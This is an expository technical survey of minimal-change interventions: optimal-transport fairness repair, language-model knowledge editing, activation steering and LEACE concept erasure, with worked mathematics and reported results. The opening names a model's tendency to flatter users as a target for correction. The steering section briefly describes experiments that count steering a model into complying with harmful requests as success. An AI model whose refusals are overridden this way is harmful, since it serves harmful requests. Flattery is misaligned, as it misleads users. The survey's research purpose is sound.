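# Minimal-change interventions: fairness repair, model editing, activation steering and targeted fine-tuning

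## What a minimal change is and how it is measured

A minimal-change intervention alters one property of a trained machine-learning model while changing the rest as little as possible. The property might be a gap between two groups' credit scores, a wrong fact in a language model, or a tendency to flatter the user. Retraining from scratch could fix any of these, but it would be very expensive and would change many other things about the model.

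Four families of methods aim for minimal change. Fairness repair shifts data or scores until they no longer differ between groups. Knowledge editing changes some of a language model's weights to alter what the model outputs for a stored fact. Activation steering adds a vector to the model's internal state while it runs, without changing the weights. Targeted fine-tuning trains the model further on a narrow set of examples, often with some constraint on how much the model can change. The target property is the one behaviour, fact or statistic that the engineer means to change. Collateral damage is unwanted change in any other behaviour. Whether a change that is small by a method's own measure also causes little collateral damage is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on the measure.

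### The common form

All four families solve, or approximate, the same problem. Among all candidates that satisfy a constraint on the target property, choose the one closest to the original:

minimise D(new, old), subject to: new satisfies the constraint on the target property.

*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) calls a repair to a network's weights minimal if |θ′ − θ| is smallest among all repairs that meet the specification. Here θ and θ′ are the weights before and after the repair, and |·| is "some user-defined measure of size", though most of the difficulty is in choosing that measure.

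Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, look for the smallest change to a language model's output distribution that meets a given condition. In one of their examples, half of all generated texts must mention a female character. Among the distributions that meet the condition, they choose the one with the least KL divergence from the original model. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The solution multiplies the probability of every text that mentions a female character by one factor and the probability of every other text by another. If 20% of the original model's texts mention a female character, the solution makes those texts 2.5 times as likely and the others 0.625 times as likely. The relative probabilities within each group stay the same.

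This change is the exact minimum, but it also alters properties that nobody asked to change. If half of the texts with a female character are about family life, compared with a tenth of the other texts, the share of all texts about family life rises from 18% to 30%.

Three choices determine what "closest" means: what is changed, how distance is measured, and the reference distribution, which is the set of inputs used to measure the size of the change or the damage it does.

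### What can move

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by matrices of numbers called weights, which are set during training and then stay the same for every prompt. The vector that a layer computes for a token is called an activation, and it differs from prompt to prompt. The model uses the last activation to compute a probability for every possible next token.

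*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", which GPT completes with "Seattle". An engineer who wants "Paris" can change a weight matrix, which affects every later prompt, or add a vector to an activation, which affects only the runs in which the engineer adds it. The engineer can also specify the output probabilities the model should have and train it towards them. Fairness repair often changes something simpler, such as a column of data or a list of scores.

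Fu and Li (2021) argue in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* that a small change in one of these places need not mean a small change in the others. Changing a single weight can alter a network's output on inputs far from the faulty one, so they treat the size of a weight change as a poor proxy for the change in what the network computes. They minimise the largest change in output instead.

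### Distances between distributions

The simplest measure of a change in weights or activations is its length, the square root of the sum of its squared components. Probability distributions require different measures, and two are most common.

KL divergence compares probabilities outcome by outcome:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ new(x) · log( new(x) / old(x) ).

If a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.9 and everything else a total of 0.1, and an intervention changes the split to 0.5 and 0.5, the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.51 (with natural logarithms). In the other direction, it is 0.37. Because KL is asymmetric and violates the triangle inequality, *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) classes it as a divergence and not a metric. The divergence of the new distribution from the old is infinite if the new one gives any probability to an outcome that had zero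 probability in the old one.

The Wasserstein distance comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching* (2026) introduces it as the work it takes to shovel one pile of sand into the shape of another. The squared version, W₂², is the smallest average of |x − y|² over all ways of moving mass from places x in one pile to places y in the other. Peyré (2025), in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners*, shows that W₂² always equals the squared difference between the means plus a term for the difference in shape. If every score in a group rises by 5 points, the shape term is zero and W₂² is 25.

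KL doesn't account for how far apart outcomes are, so it can disagree completely with Wasserstein distance. Suppose one distribution has all its mass at a credit score of 600 and another has all its mass at 601. The Wasserstein distance between them is 1, and it rises to 200 if the second distribution moves to 800. KL is infinite in both cases. The size of the difference matters to someone whose loan depends on the score, so fairness repair uses Wasserstein distance to move each group's scores to a compromise distribution, called the barycentre. Work on language models mostly reports KL, because there is no natural distance between next tokens such as "Seattle" and "Paris", although one can be defined, as in the document distances built on word embeddings that Peyré describes.

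### Weighted length, and a formula that several methods share

Euclidean length treats every direction in activation space alike, but activations are much larger along some directions than others, and some coordinates rise and fall together. The second-moment matrix Σ records both patterns. It is the average of hhᵀ over activations h from the reference distribution, so its entry in row 1, column 2 is the average product of the first and second coordinates.

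The weighted squared norm of a change δ is δᵀΣδ, which equals the average of (δᵀh)² over the reference inputs h. Adding δ to one row of a weight matrix changes that row's output on input h by δᵀh, so the weighted squared norm is the average squared change in that output.

Now suppose the change must have a set effect a along some direction d, so that dᵀδ = a. To find the cheapest such δ, introduce a multiplier λ and set the derivative of δᵀΣδ − 2λ(dᵀδ − a) to zero. This gives Σδ = λd, hence δ = λΣ⁻¹d (assuming that Σ has an inverse). Putting that back into the constraint gives λ = a / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d), and so

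δ = a Σ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d), with cost a² / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d).

If Σ is the identity matrix, the answer points straight along d and is simply the shortest change. Otherwise it bends away from d.

A two-dimensional example shows how far the direction of δ can differ from d. Let d = (1, 0) and a = 1, and suppose 90% of reference inputs are (1, 1) and 10% are (1, −1), so Σ = [[1, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. Then Σ⁻¹d = (1, −0.8)/0.36 and dᵀΣ⁻¹d = 1/0.36, so the formula gives δ = (1, −0.8).

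| Change δ | Length | Weighted cost | Disturbance on input (1, 1) | Disturbance on input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest: (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Least weighted cost: (1, −0.8) | 1.28 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 1.8 |

Both changes have the required effect along d. The second is 28% longer but causes about a third as much disturbance overall, because its extra component nearly cancels the disturbance on the common input. On the rare input, it causes more disturbance than the shortest change. Which of the two is "minimal" depends on the distance used, and the mathematics does not determine which distance to choose.

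The same formula appears in knowledge editing. ROME (Meng and colleagues) sets the output for one input vector k, which represents the subject of the fact, while changing the outputs for other inputs as little as possible. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026) gives the resulting weight change as r kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where r is the desired output minus the current output and C is the second-moment matrix. Row by row, this is the formula above with k in place of d. In *Moir*, Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) prove the version for many facts at once. They also show that no weighting of the output errors changes the solution, so the reference distribution affects the edit only through the second-moment matrix.

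Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, arrive at the same quadratic measure for activation steering. Here δ is a shift in the activation, which can also move it along directions that represent unrelated features. They define collateral damage as the expected squared movement along those directions, which is again δᵀΣδ. This is a geometric quantity and only a proxy for damage to behaviour. Since nobody can list all the features, they use the second-moment matrix of activations on ordinary text as Σ. Their method, COAST, also keeps the activation's length fixed, and with this constraint the problem no longer has a closed-form solution in general.

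KL divergence also reduces to a weighted length when changes are small. In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a vector u to the last activation before the output and show that the KL divergence for the next token is about ½uᵀFu, where the Fisher information matrix F takes the place of Σ. The term uᵀFu is the variance, across possible next tokens, of the change in each token's raw score. Adding a vector that raises every token's score equally gives a KL divergence of zero, however long the vector is, because the probabilities don't change.

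Their measurements show that length and KL can be only loosely related. On 100 prompts with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, they steered towards answers that a separate scoring model rates highly. Without a penalty, the vectors had a total length of 475 and the KL was 162. The Fisher penalty reduced the length to 340 and the KL to 47.5, a fall of less than a third in length and more than two thirds in KL. An older method, AISP, produced vectors over five times as long as the unpenalised ones, but its KL of 304 was not quite double theirs. Penalising plain length brought KL down to 0.92, but a change can be small because it has little effect, and these answers scored worse than the best of 256 samples from the untouched model.

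### The reference distribution

Reversing the mix in the earlier two-dimensional case makes 10% of inputs (1, 1) and 90% (1, −1). The change (1, −0.8), computed for the old mix, now has a weighted size of 2.92, almost three times that of the plain shortest change. The optimisation was done correctly, but for the wrong mix of inputs.

Knowledge editors commonly estimate the second-moment matrix from Wikipedia, which contains little code or worked mathematics. Kwon and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with text that the model itself generated, starting each sample from one random token, without changing the editing algorithm. After 20,000 edits to Qwen3-8B with an editor called AlphaEdit, the model scored 79.9% on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, compared with 10.9% when the matrix came from Wikipedia. Scores on encyclopaedic knowledge stayed near their starting level with either matrix,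 so testing only that knowledge would have missed the drop in maths performance. Kwon and colleagues tested three model families, all with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and do not claim that self-generated text is the best possible reference.

Measuring change in a language model's outputs is also difficult because the text it generates becomes part of its next input. Entesari and colleagues measured the KL figures above on text generated by the unsteered model. When the steered model generates its own text, each altered token changes the context for every later token, so the model can reach contexts where the change was not measured. The guarantees for their Fisher approximation also hold only for small steering vectors.

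### Small, narrow and acceptable

Claims about minimal change often conflate three properties, though a change can have one without the others. A change is small if it scores low on the method's own measure. It is narrow if the model's behaviour differs only in the target property. It is acceptable if the people responsible for the model, or affected by its decisions, would endorse the result.

Fu and Li give a toy example of how a small correction can affect more inputs than it should. A network with two inputs between 0 and 1 should never output more than 2, but at (0.9, 0.9) it outputs 2.6. The smallest correction that repairs the faulty region subtracts half of each input, which lowers that output to 1.7. If applied to all inputs, this correction would also change outputs that were already acceptable. Fu and Li therefore add a second small network that switches the correction off outside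 the faulty region. They list minimality, locality and limited side effects as separate requirements.

Sometimes the method's own measure does track behaviour. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation stronger than −0.9 between their weighted cost and accuracy on each of six benchmarks. This is encouraging, but it comes from one model, and much of the correlation may reflect steering strength. Stronger steering raises the weighted cost and lowers accuracy, so plain length would probably correlate strongly with accuracy too.

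A change can be narrow without being acceptable. In the same experiments, steering counts as successful when the model complies with harmful requests, and the aim is to achieve this while keeping ordinary benchmark scores intact. A developer could agree that such a change is narrow and still refuse to release the model. A change can also be too narrow. If an edit makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris, the model should also answer "France" when asked which country the tower is in. An edit that left the old country in place would be narrower, but the model would then contradict itself.

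## Repairing data and scores for fairness with optimal transport

A lender can delete race and sex from its records and still produce scores that differ between groups, because features such as postcode and working hours carry some of the same information. Fairness repair removes the difference directly. Its usual target property is demographic parity, the requirement that predictions have the same distribution in every protected group. For a score g and any two groups s and s′, this means

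P(g ≤ t | s) = P(g ≤ t | s′) for every value t.

The condition guarantees equal pass rates at whatever threshold the lender later picks, which equal average scores would not. The largest gap between the two sides, over all t, is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance. It is 0 under parity and 1 when everyone in one group outscores everyone in the other.

A lender can achieve parity between groups by picking one common score distribution and using optimal transport to move each group's scores onto it with as little squared movement as possible. This keeps much more of the scores' information than giving every applicant a 55 or assigning scores at random, which would also achieve parity but make the scores useless.

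### The quantile map

When each person has a single score, the total squared change needed to move a group onto a new distribution is smallest if its members stay in order. Suppose two people score a and b, with a < b, and their new scores must be c and d, with c < d. Giving c to the lower scorer and d to the higher one makes the total (a − c)² + (b − d)². Swapping them adds 2(b − a)(d − c), which is positive, so any plan that reverses two people has a larger total than it needs to.

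Keeping people in order means matching quantiles. A person's quantile is the fraction of their own group that scores no higher than they do. Let F_s turn a score in group s into a quantile, and let Q_s turn a quantile back into a score. The cheapest map from group s to a common distribution ν is then

T_s(x) = Q_ν(F_s(x)),

which first finds the person's quantile in the group and then reads off the score that ν has at that quantile. The squared Wasserstein distance is the average of (Q_s(u) − Q_ν(u))² over all quantiles u between 0 and 1.

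The barycentre is the ν that minimises the sum of these squared distances, weighted by each group's share of the population, p_s. At any one quantile, the weighted mean of the groups' values minimises the weighted sum of squared distances to them, so the barycentre's quantile function is Σ p_s Q_s(u). A repaired score is the weighted average of the scores held by people at the same rank in each group.

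Chzhen, Denis and colleagues (2020), in *Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters*, illustrate this with salaries. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of workers, and at some rank minority workers earn 40,000 while majority workers earn 50,000. The repaired salary for both is 0.2 × 40,000 + 0.8 × 50,000 = 48,000. Each minority worker gains 8,000 and each majority worker loses 2,000, but total pay doesn't change because there are four majority workers for every minority worker.

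### An example with two groups

In an example with two groups of equal size, scores in group A follow a normal distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 10, written N(60, 10²), and scores in group B follow N(50, 5²). Someone z standard deviations above their group's mean scores 60 + 10z in A or 50 + 5z in B. The average of the two is 55 + 7.5z, so the barycentre is N(55, 7.5²).

The repair lowers the score of a member of A by 5 + 2.5z points and raises the score of a member of B by 5 + 2.5z points. Since z has mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared change in each group is 25 + 6.25 = 31.25, so the root-mean-square change is about 5.6 points.

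With a pass mark of 62.5, about 40% of group A and 0.6% of group B pass before the repair. Afterwards, about 16% of each group pass. A repaired score of 62.5 corresponds to an original score of 70 in group A and 55 in group B, so the repair has the same effect as setting a different pass mark for each group.

### Why no fair predictor can stay closer

The 31.25 in this example is a floor for every fair predictor, including those that don't use quantiles at all. Let f* be the best unconstrained predictor, which gives the average outcome for people with a certain set of features in a certain group. The noise around f* averages to zero, so the squared error of any other predictor g is the unavoidable noise plus the mean of (f* − g)². The most accurate fair predictor is thus the fair predictor closest to f*. The theorem that Chzhen and colleagues prove is

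min over fair g of E(f* − g)² = min over ν of Σ p_s W₂²(ν_s, ν),

where ν_s is the distribution of f* in group s. They show that neither side can be smaller than the other.

For one direction, let g be any fair predictor. By parity, its predictions have the same distribution ν in every group. Pairing each person's f* with their g is one way of moving ν_s onto ν, and W₂²(ν_s, ν) is by definition the smallest mean squared difference that any such pairing can achieve. So the mean squared difference between g and f* in each group s is at least W₂²(ν_s, ν), and the weighted average over groups is at least the minimum on the right.

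For the other direction, we use the quantile map to move each group's scores to the barycentre. If the scores in each group have a density (roughly, no two people tie), their quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The mapped scores then have the barycentre as their distribution in every group, so the repaired predictor is fair. Its squared distance from f* equals the optimal transport cost because the quantile map minimizes that cost. This fair predictor therefore attains the minimum on the right, and the two sides are equal.

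In practice nobody knows f* or the true quantiles, so Chzhen and colleagues estimate f* with any standard model, sort its predictions within each group, and read the quantiles off the sorted lists. They also add a random amount of about 0.00001 to each prediction to break ties. Sorting requires people's features and groups but not their outcomes. The expected KS distance that remains is at most 6/√(N + 1), where N is the number of people in the smaller sorted group, however poor the model is. When N is 10,000, this bound is about 0.06.

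### What parity cost on five datasets

Chzhen and colleagues tested the repair on five datasets, averaging over 30 random splits into training and test data. The results below are for random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees.

| Prediction | Protected attribute | Squared error before → after | Rise in error | KS distance before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime in US communities | Race | 0.020 → 0.033 | 65% | 0.45 → 0.08 |
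| Law students' grades | Race | 0.046 → 0.064 | 39% | 0.11 → 0.02 |
| Young Americans' grades | Race | 0.055 → 0.070 | 27% | 0.55 → 0.03 |
| Portuguese pupils' final grades | Gender | 3.59 → 4.18 | 16% | 0.45 → 0.02 |
| University students' first-semester grades | Gender | 1.31 → 1.49 | 14% | 0.10 → 0.01 |

The repair removed most of the disparity in every case, but the increase in error didn't correspond to the size of the original gap. For the law students, the KS distance was only 0.11 before repair, yet error rose by 39%, while for the Portuguese pupils it was 0.45 and error rose by 16%. Some of this may be estimation error, since the theorem gives the increase only when f* is known.

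A lender who can tolerate some disparity may prefer an earlier technique that builds the fairness constraint into training. On the crime data, that technique left a KS distance of 0.13, with a squared error of 0.029. On average across the five datasets, the barycentre repair had about 12% more error than the earlier technique but about 53% less disparity.

These errors are also measured against recorded outcomes. If employers have underpaid a group for years, a model that predicts fairer salaries will look less accurate on their payroll data. The measured loss of accuracy then includes both real damage and the correction the repair is supposed to make, and the experiments can't separate the two.

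### Repairing the features instead of the score

An organisation that can't change its classifier can repair the features that go into it. Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, define a total repair as one that gives the features the same distribution in both groups. Any classifier that uses only the repaired features then accepts both groups at the same rate.

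They connect this to how accurately someone could guess a person's group from the features. The lowest possible error rate, averaged over the two groups, is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. In the example with groups A and B, TV is about 0.55, so the best guess from the score alone would be right about 77% of the time. After total repair, it would be right only 50% of the time.

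Del Barrio and colleagues also bound the accuracy that a classifier loses. Let η_s(x) be the probability of success for someone in group s with features x, and suppose that moving x by one unit changes this probability by at most K. The best classifier predicts success when η is above ½. Moving a person from x to T(x) matters only if η crosses ½ on the way, and the extra chance of error is then at most 2|η(x) − η(T(x))|, which is at most 2K times the distance moved. Averaging over everyone gives

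extra error ≤ 2√2 · K · (Σ p_s W₂²(μ_s, ν))^½,

where μ_s is the original distribution of features in group s and ν is the common one. The barycentre makes the right-hand side as small as possible, and for two groups the bound becomes 2√2 · K · √(p₀p₁) · W₂(μ₀, μ₁). In the example, if each point of score changes the probability of success by at most one percentage point, the bound is about 16 percentage points of extra error. That is too loose to predict much, but it does justify the choice of target.

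The proof has a gap because the classifier it applies to the repaired features still uses each person's group as an input. The bound therefore covers only the harm from moving features, not the harm from withholding the group. Suppose two groups of equal size have identical features, but 90% of one group succeed and 10% of the other. The features already satisfy parity, so the repair changes nothing and the bound is zero. But without the group as an input, the classifier's error rises from 10% to 50%.

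Their experiment used the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a logistic regression model and a random forest on five numerical features, then repaired only the 2,500 test records. Before the repair, the disparate impact, which is the rate of high-income predictions for women divided by the rate for men, was 0.496 for logistic regression and 0.484 for the random forest. Under a US hiring guideline, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. Total repair raised the ratio to 1 for both classifiers, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.9 to 1.1.

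The error of logistic regression rose from 20.64% to 20.77%. The random forest's error rose from 16.8% to 20.45%, nearly thirty times as much, although the records and their movements were the same. At least here, the size of the movement was a poor guide to how much accuracy would be lost. Part of the reason is probably that a forest's predictions jump at sharp cut-offs, so small shifts in a feature can flip them.

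Two groups of unequal size can't be matched one to one, so the optimal plan splits some people between several destinations. When del Barrio and colleagues gave each person the average of their destinations, disparate impact was 0.94 for one classifier and 1.10 for the other, where 1 is parity, and errors rose to 21.8% and 22.7%. They reached exact parity only by replacing each record with several weighted copies. That works for a dataset, but a bank assessing a single applicant has to draw one of the copies at random or combine the decisions on all of them.

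### Going only part of the way

Total repair may reduce accuracy more than an organisation will accept. Geometric repair moves everyone a fraction λ of the way to their destination. Random repair, which del Barrio and colleagues propose, moves a randomly chosen fraction λ of people all the way and leaves everyone else unchanged. The table shows both methods applied to groups A and B, with total repair for comparison. The last row shows the result of moving group B onto group A's distribution and leaving A unchanged.

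| Repair | Pass rate in A | Pass rate in B | Mean squared movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 0.6% | 0 |
| Geometric, λ = 0.5 | 28.4% | 5.5% | 7.8 |
| Random, λ = 0.5 | 28.0% | 8.2% | 15.6 |
| Total, to the barycentre | 15.9% | 15.9% | 31.25 |
| Group B onto A's distribution | 40.1% | 40.1% | 62.5 |

Geometric repair involves half as much squared movement as random repair, but it closes less of the gap in pass rates. In an extreme example from Del Barrio and colleagues, one group's scores are spread evenly between 10 and 11 and the other's between −11 and −10. Geometric repair moves the groups closer together, but they don't overlap until λ passes 95%, so until then anyone can tell from a score which group it came from. Under random repair, the total variation distance between the two groups' scores is never more than 1 − λ.

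On the Adult data, they looked for the smallest λ at which the confidence interval for disparate impact reached 0.8. With logistic regression, random repair needed λ = 0.3 and had an error of 20.68%, while geometric repair needed 0.55 and had an error of 21.36%. With the random forest, both needed 0.5, and the error was 19.27% for random repair and 20.76% for geometric repair. Random repair had the lower error with both classifiers, but it can give two applicants with identical records different scores by chance, which would be hard to explain to the one who scored lower.

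### New applicants and small labelled samples

A transport plan computed from a sample specifies where to move each sampled person's data, but it doesn't cover new applicants. Solving the problem again for each one is slow, because the time grows with roughly the cube of the number of people. A single score puts people in order, so a new person's destination can be set between those of their neighbours. Points in several dimensions, such as applicants' features or a language model's activations, have no such order. The nearest equivalent is cyclical monotonicity, which holds when reassigning destinations among any set of points can't reduce the total squared distance moved.

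De-Diego, Gordaliza and López-Fidalgo (2025), in *A Proposal of Smooth Interpolation to Optimal Transport for Restoring Biased Data*, extend a plan to every possible point while keeping this property. They first assign a new person one of the destinations already in the plan, then smooth the map so that similar people get similar repairs. In simulations with 200 to 300 people per group, they repaired the training data with the original plan and the test data with the extension. Of the three classifiers they tried, gradient boosting, which adds decision trees one at a time to correct earlier errors, gave the best balance of accuracy and parity.

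They also used a lending dataset of 1,000 German bank customers, in which those aged 25 or under had received good credit ratings at about 0.8 times the rate of older customers. Logistic regression and gradient boosting, trained on the unrepaired records, produced lower ratios on average, widening the gap already in the data. The method assumes that later customers come from the same population as the original ones.

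Group labels are often scarcer than records. In *Optimal Transport for Fairness* (2024), Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten learn a repair from a small labelled sample and apply it to a large archive. They estimate each group's distribution on a grid of points and compute a transport plan from that distribution to the barycentre. To repair an archived record, they round each feature at random to one of the two nearest grid points and draw its new value at random from the plan. The archive still needs group labels, or good estimates of them.

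They also narrow the target property. On the Adult data, they repair differences between men and women within each education level, but leave alone any difference in how many men and women went to college. They regard that difference as a structural unfairness that data repair shouldn't try to fix. Someone who thinks unequal access to college is the main injustice would find this repair too narrow.

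Langbridge and colleagues measure the remaining disparity as a KL divergence between the groups' features, averaged over both directions. On real data, with 10,000 labelled records and 35,222 archived ones, the divergence in the archive fell from 1.31 to 0.37 for weekly working hours and from 0.55 to 0.31 for age. In simulations with 500 labelled and 5,000 archived records, it fell from about 6.3 to about 0.4. The repair therefore also works on new records, though less completely on real data. They leave the study of how much the repair reduces the data's usefulness to future work.

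### Repair without group labels

In many places, organisations aren't allowed to ask about race or religion. Zhou and Mareček (2023), in *Group-blind optimal transport to group parity and its constrained variants*, use a single map for everybody. Their method requires knowing how features are distributed within each group in the wider population, for example from a census, but not which group each person belongs to.

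The map gives each original score a set of probabilities for its new score. For parity, the same share of each group must receive each new score. One of their small examples has two possible scores and two groups of three people. In the first group, one person scores low and two score high, and in the second, two score low and one scores high. Giving everyone a low or high score with equal probability makes the groups' distributions the same, but the new scores then contain no information about the old ones. With only two scores, every blind map that achieves exact parity loses this information, because low and high scorers must have the same chance of each new score.

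With more possible scores, the map can keep some information, but it still has to mix people from score ranges where one group is common with people from ranges where the other group is. A blind map therefore loses the order within each group, which the barycentre repair preserves. Zhou and Mareček search for the map that satisfies the constraint with the least distortion, and they can allow a little disparity to reduce the distortion further.

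They tested it with random forests on the Adult data and on COMPAS, which records whether criminal defendants reoffended. A nearly total blind repair improved disparate impact about as much as an older method that learns new features from labelled data. It was also more consistent across ten test splits and lost fairly little accuracy. The barycentre repair nearly closed the gap in the repaired features, but it lost more accuracy on the Adult data, and its effect on disparate impact was unstable. Zhou and Mareček suspect that it made the records unlike the forest's training data. Their own map avoids this by preserving the overall distribution of features, so the choice of reference distribution matters here too.

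The results also depended on which features were repaired. For sex on the Adult data, they first repaired age and working hours, which showed the largest gaps. Disparate impact improved less than it did for race, seemingly because the forest relied heavily on education, which had a smaller gap. When they repaired age and education instead, parity improved on average and accuracy fell. One limitation is that they took the group distributions from the datasets' own labels. An organisation using census figures would face a further error if its applicants differ from the general population.

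### What survives and what breaks

The barycentre repair keeps the average score of the whole population and the order of people within each group, including any mistakes in that order. If a model ranks members of group B inaccurately against one another because its training data included few of them, the repair changes their scores but leaves that ranking just as inaccurate.

Repair can even widen gaps within a group. In the example, it increases group B's standard deviation from 5 to 7.5. If B contains two subgroups with average scores of 52 and 48, their repaired averages are 58 and 52, so the gap grows from 4 points to 6. Parity between A and B doesn't prevent this, because it is defined without reference to subgroups.

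Other fairness criteria can break as well. Equalised odds requires a classifier to pass the same share of qualified people in each group (the true positive rate, TPR) and the same share of unqualified people (the false positive rate, FPR). If it holds, the difference between the groups' pass rates is

(difference in the groups' shares of qualified people) × (TPR − FPR).

Suppose 40% of one group and 20% of the other would repay a loan, and in each group a classifier approves 80% of those who would repay and 10% of those who wouldn't. It then approves 38% of the first group and 24% of the second. Making these overall approval rates equal breaks equalised odds, unless the groups have equal shares of people who would repay or the classifier approves people who would and wouldn't repay equally often, which makes it useless. Del Barrio, Gordaliza and Loubes (2020) state the general version of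 this conflict in *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning*. More careful transport can't resolve it, because the criteria themselves conflict.

Calibration requires that people with the same score have the same chance of success, whichever group they belong to. Suppose the original scores in the example were calibrated percentages. After repair, members of A with a 70% chance of success and members of B with a 55% chance both score 62.5. A loan officer who sees only the repaired score will underestimate the A members' chances and overestimate the B members'.

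Repairing features one at a time can miss the disparity. Suppose two features each take the values 1 and −1 equally often in both groups, but always agree in one group and always differ in the other. Repairing each feature separately would change nothing, yet a classifier that passes people whose features agree would pass everyone in the first group and nobody in the second. On the Adult data, the feature-by-feature repair left disparate impact at 0.94 for logistic regression and 1.09 for the random forest, with higher error than the joint repair with weighted copies. The joint repair is harder to compute and needs more data as the number of features grows, which is why Langbridge and colleagues work feature by feature.

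### People whose scores go down

The most common moral complaint about this kind of repair is that it levels down. In the example, with 1,000 people in each group, 242 members of A lose their pass and 153 members of B gain one, so about 90 fewer people pass in total. Two people with the same original score can also get different decisions because of their group. A member of A with a score of 65 fails, even though a member of B with a score of 60 passes. The 2020 review describes different outcomes for people who differ only in a protected attribute as disparate treatment, which is itself a form of discrimination.

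A defender of the repair can reply that it leaves the average score unchanged, and that the drop in passes comes from keeping the pass mark at 62.5. Lowering the mark to about 61.2 would restore the original total, with roughly 204 passes in each group. When places are limited, as in a school or a hiring round, any method that admits more of B must admit fewer of A. This argument is weaker for loans or medical treatment, where helping one person need not take anything from another.

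Another reply is that the higher scores may be wrong too. Chzhen and colleagues describe the market salaries in their example as possibly discriminatory. If past bias raised one group's scores and lowered the other's, moving both to a point in between corrects both errors. But that point depends on the sizes of the groups, and the calculation doesn't measure how much bias each one experienced. If employers underpaid a minority and paid everyone else correctly, the right repair would raise the minority's pay and leave everyone else's unchanged.

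The same mathematics also allows levelling up. Moving group B onto A's distribution gives both groups a pass rate of 40% and lowers hardly anyone's score (only those in the bottom 2% or so of B). Its transport cost, measured by squared distance, is 62.5, exactly twice the barycentre's. It also nearly doubles the number of passes, which a lender can afford only if enough of the new borrowers repay. Zhou and Mareček likewise leave the target distribution open. The barycentre has the lowest transport cost because squared distance is the same for a loss of 5 points as for a gain of 5. Anyone who thinks a loss matters more than a gain of the same size should use a different cost function, and the lowest-cost repair would then usually have a different target.

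## Removing or shifting a concept in a model's activations with the least movement

An activation is a list of numbers, like an applicant's record but with hundreds or thousands of entries, so the mathematics of fairness repair carries over to language models. Two classes of text, such as biographies of men and of women or toxic and harmless comments, replace the two groups of applicants. An engineer can remove the difference between the classes' activations or move one class's activations onto the other's. Language models add a complication because later layers compute with the changed activations, so a small movement at one layer can have a large effect on the output.

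### Erasing a concept

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest change to the activations that stops every linear classifier from telling the classes apart. A linear classifier scores an activation x with a weighted sum, b + wᵀx. They prove that such classifiers are useless exactly when all classes have the same mean activation.

Classifiers usually train on a convex loss, such as the log loss of logistic regression. For a convex loss, Jensen's inequality implies that replacing every activation with the mean of its class can't raise a linear classifier's expected loss. If the class means are all equal, this replacement gives every activation the same score, so no linear classifier can have a lower expected loss than the best one that ignores the activation. If the means differ, a small weight along the difference lowers the log loss.

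Sending every activation to zero would also make the means equal, but it would destroy everything else. LEACE picks the affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) with the smallest mean squared movement. Suppose there are two classes, whose means differ by d. Let μ be the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix, which is the second-moment matrix of the activations after subtracting μ. The LEACE map is then

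r(x) = x − d · vᵀ(x − μ), with v = Σ⁻¹d / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d).

The first section's formula for the smallest change, with a = 1, gives the vector v. This follows from writing the map as x − A(x − μ). The class means coincide after the map only if Ad = d, so each row aᵢ of A must satisfy aᵢᵀd = dᵢ. The average squared movement of coordinate i is aᵢᵀΣaᵢ. Minimising this under the constraint is the same problem as in the first section, and the solution is aᵢ = dᵢv. Belrose and colleagues show that the map is also optimal for every other norm that comes from an inner product.

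In a two-dimensional example, two equally common classes have means that differ by 2 in the first coordinate and are equal in the second. The overall mean is zero and the covariance matrix is Σ = [[2, 0.8], [0.8, 1]]. Older erasure methods use an orthogonal projection, which sets the first coordinate to zero and gives a mean squared movement of 2. LEACE replaces the first coordinate with 0.8 times the second, which is the best linear prediction of the first from the second. This reduces the mean squared movement to 1.36, and the classes still end up with equal means because the second coordinate has the same mean in both.

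LEACE equalises only the class means. The classes can still differ in spread or shape, and a nonlinear classifier can use those differences. LEACE is also weaker than demographic parity, because it guarantees that every linear score has the same average in each class, but not the same distribution. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that some linear scores can therefore still rank people by class. Suppose everyone in one class scores 0, while 90% of the other class score −1 and 10% score 9. Both classes average 0, but a random member of the first outscores a random member of the second 90% of the time.

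### What erasure did to BERT and LLaMA

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT, an early language model, using short online biographies labelled with gender and profession. After erasure, logistic regression predicted gender no better than chance, and a profession classifier's accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

The measure of bias was the gap in true positive rates, which is the share of women in a profession whom the classifier identifies correctly minus the share of men. The root-mean-square gap across professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the profession classifier to the erased activations brought accuracy back up to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 0.158. This is probably because LEACE equalises the mean activations of men and women overall, while the gap compares men and women within each profession. Male and female nurses can still have different mean activations,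 and a refitted classifier can use the difference.

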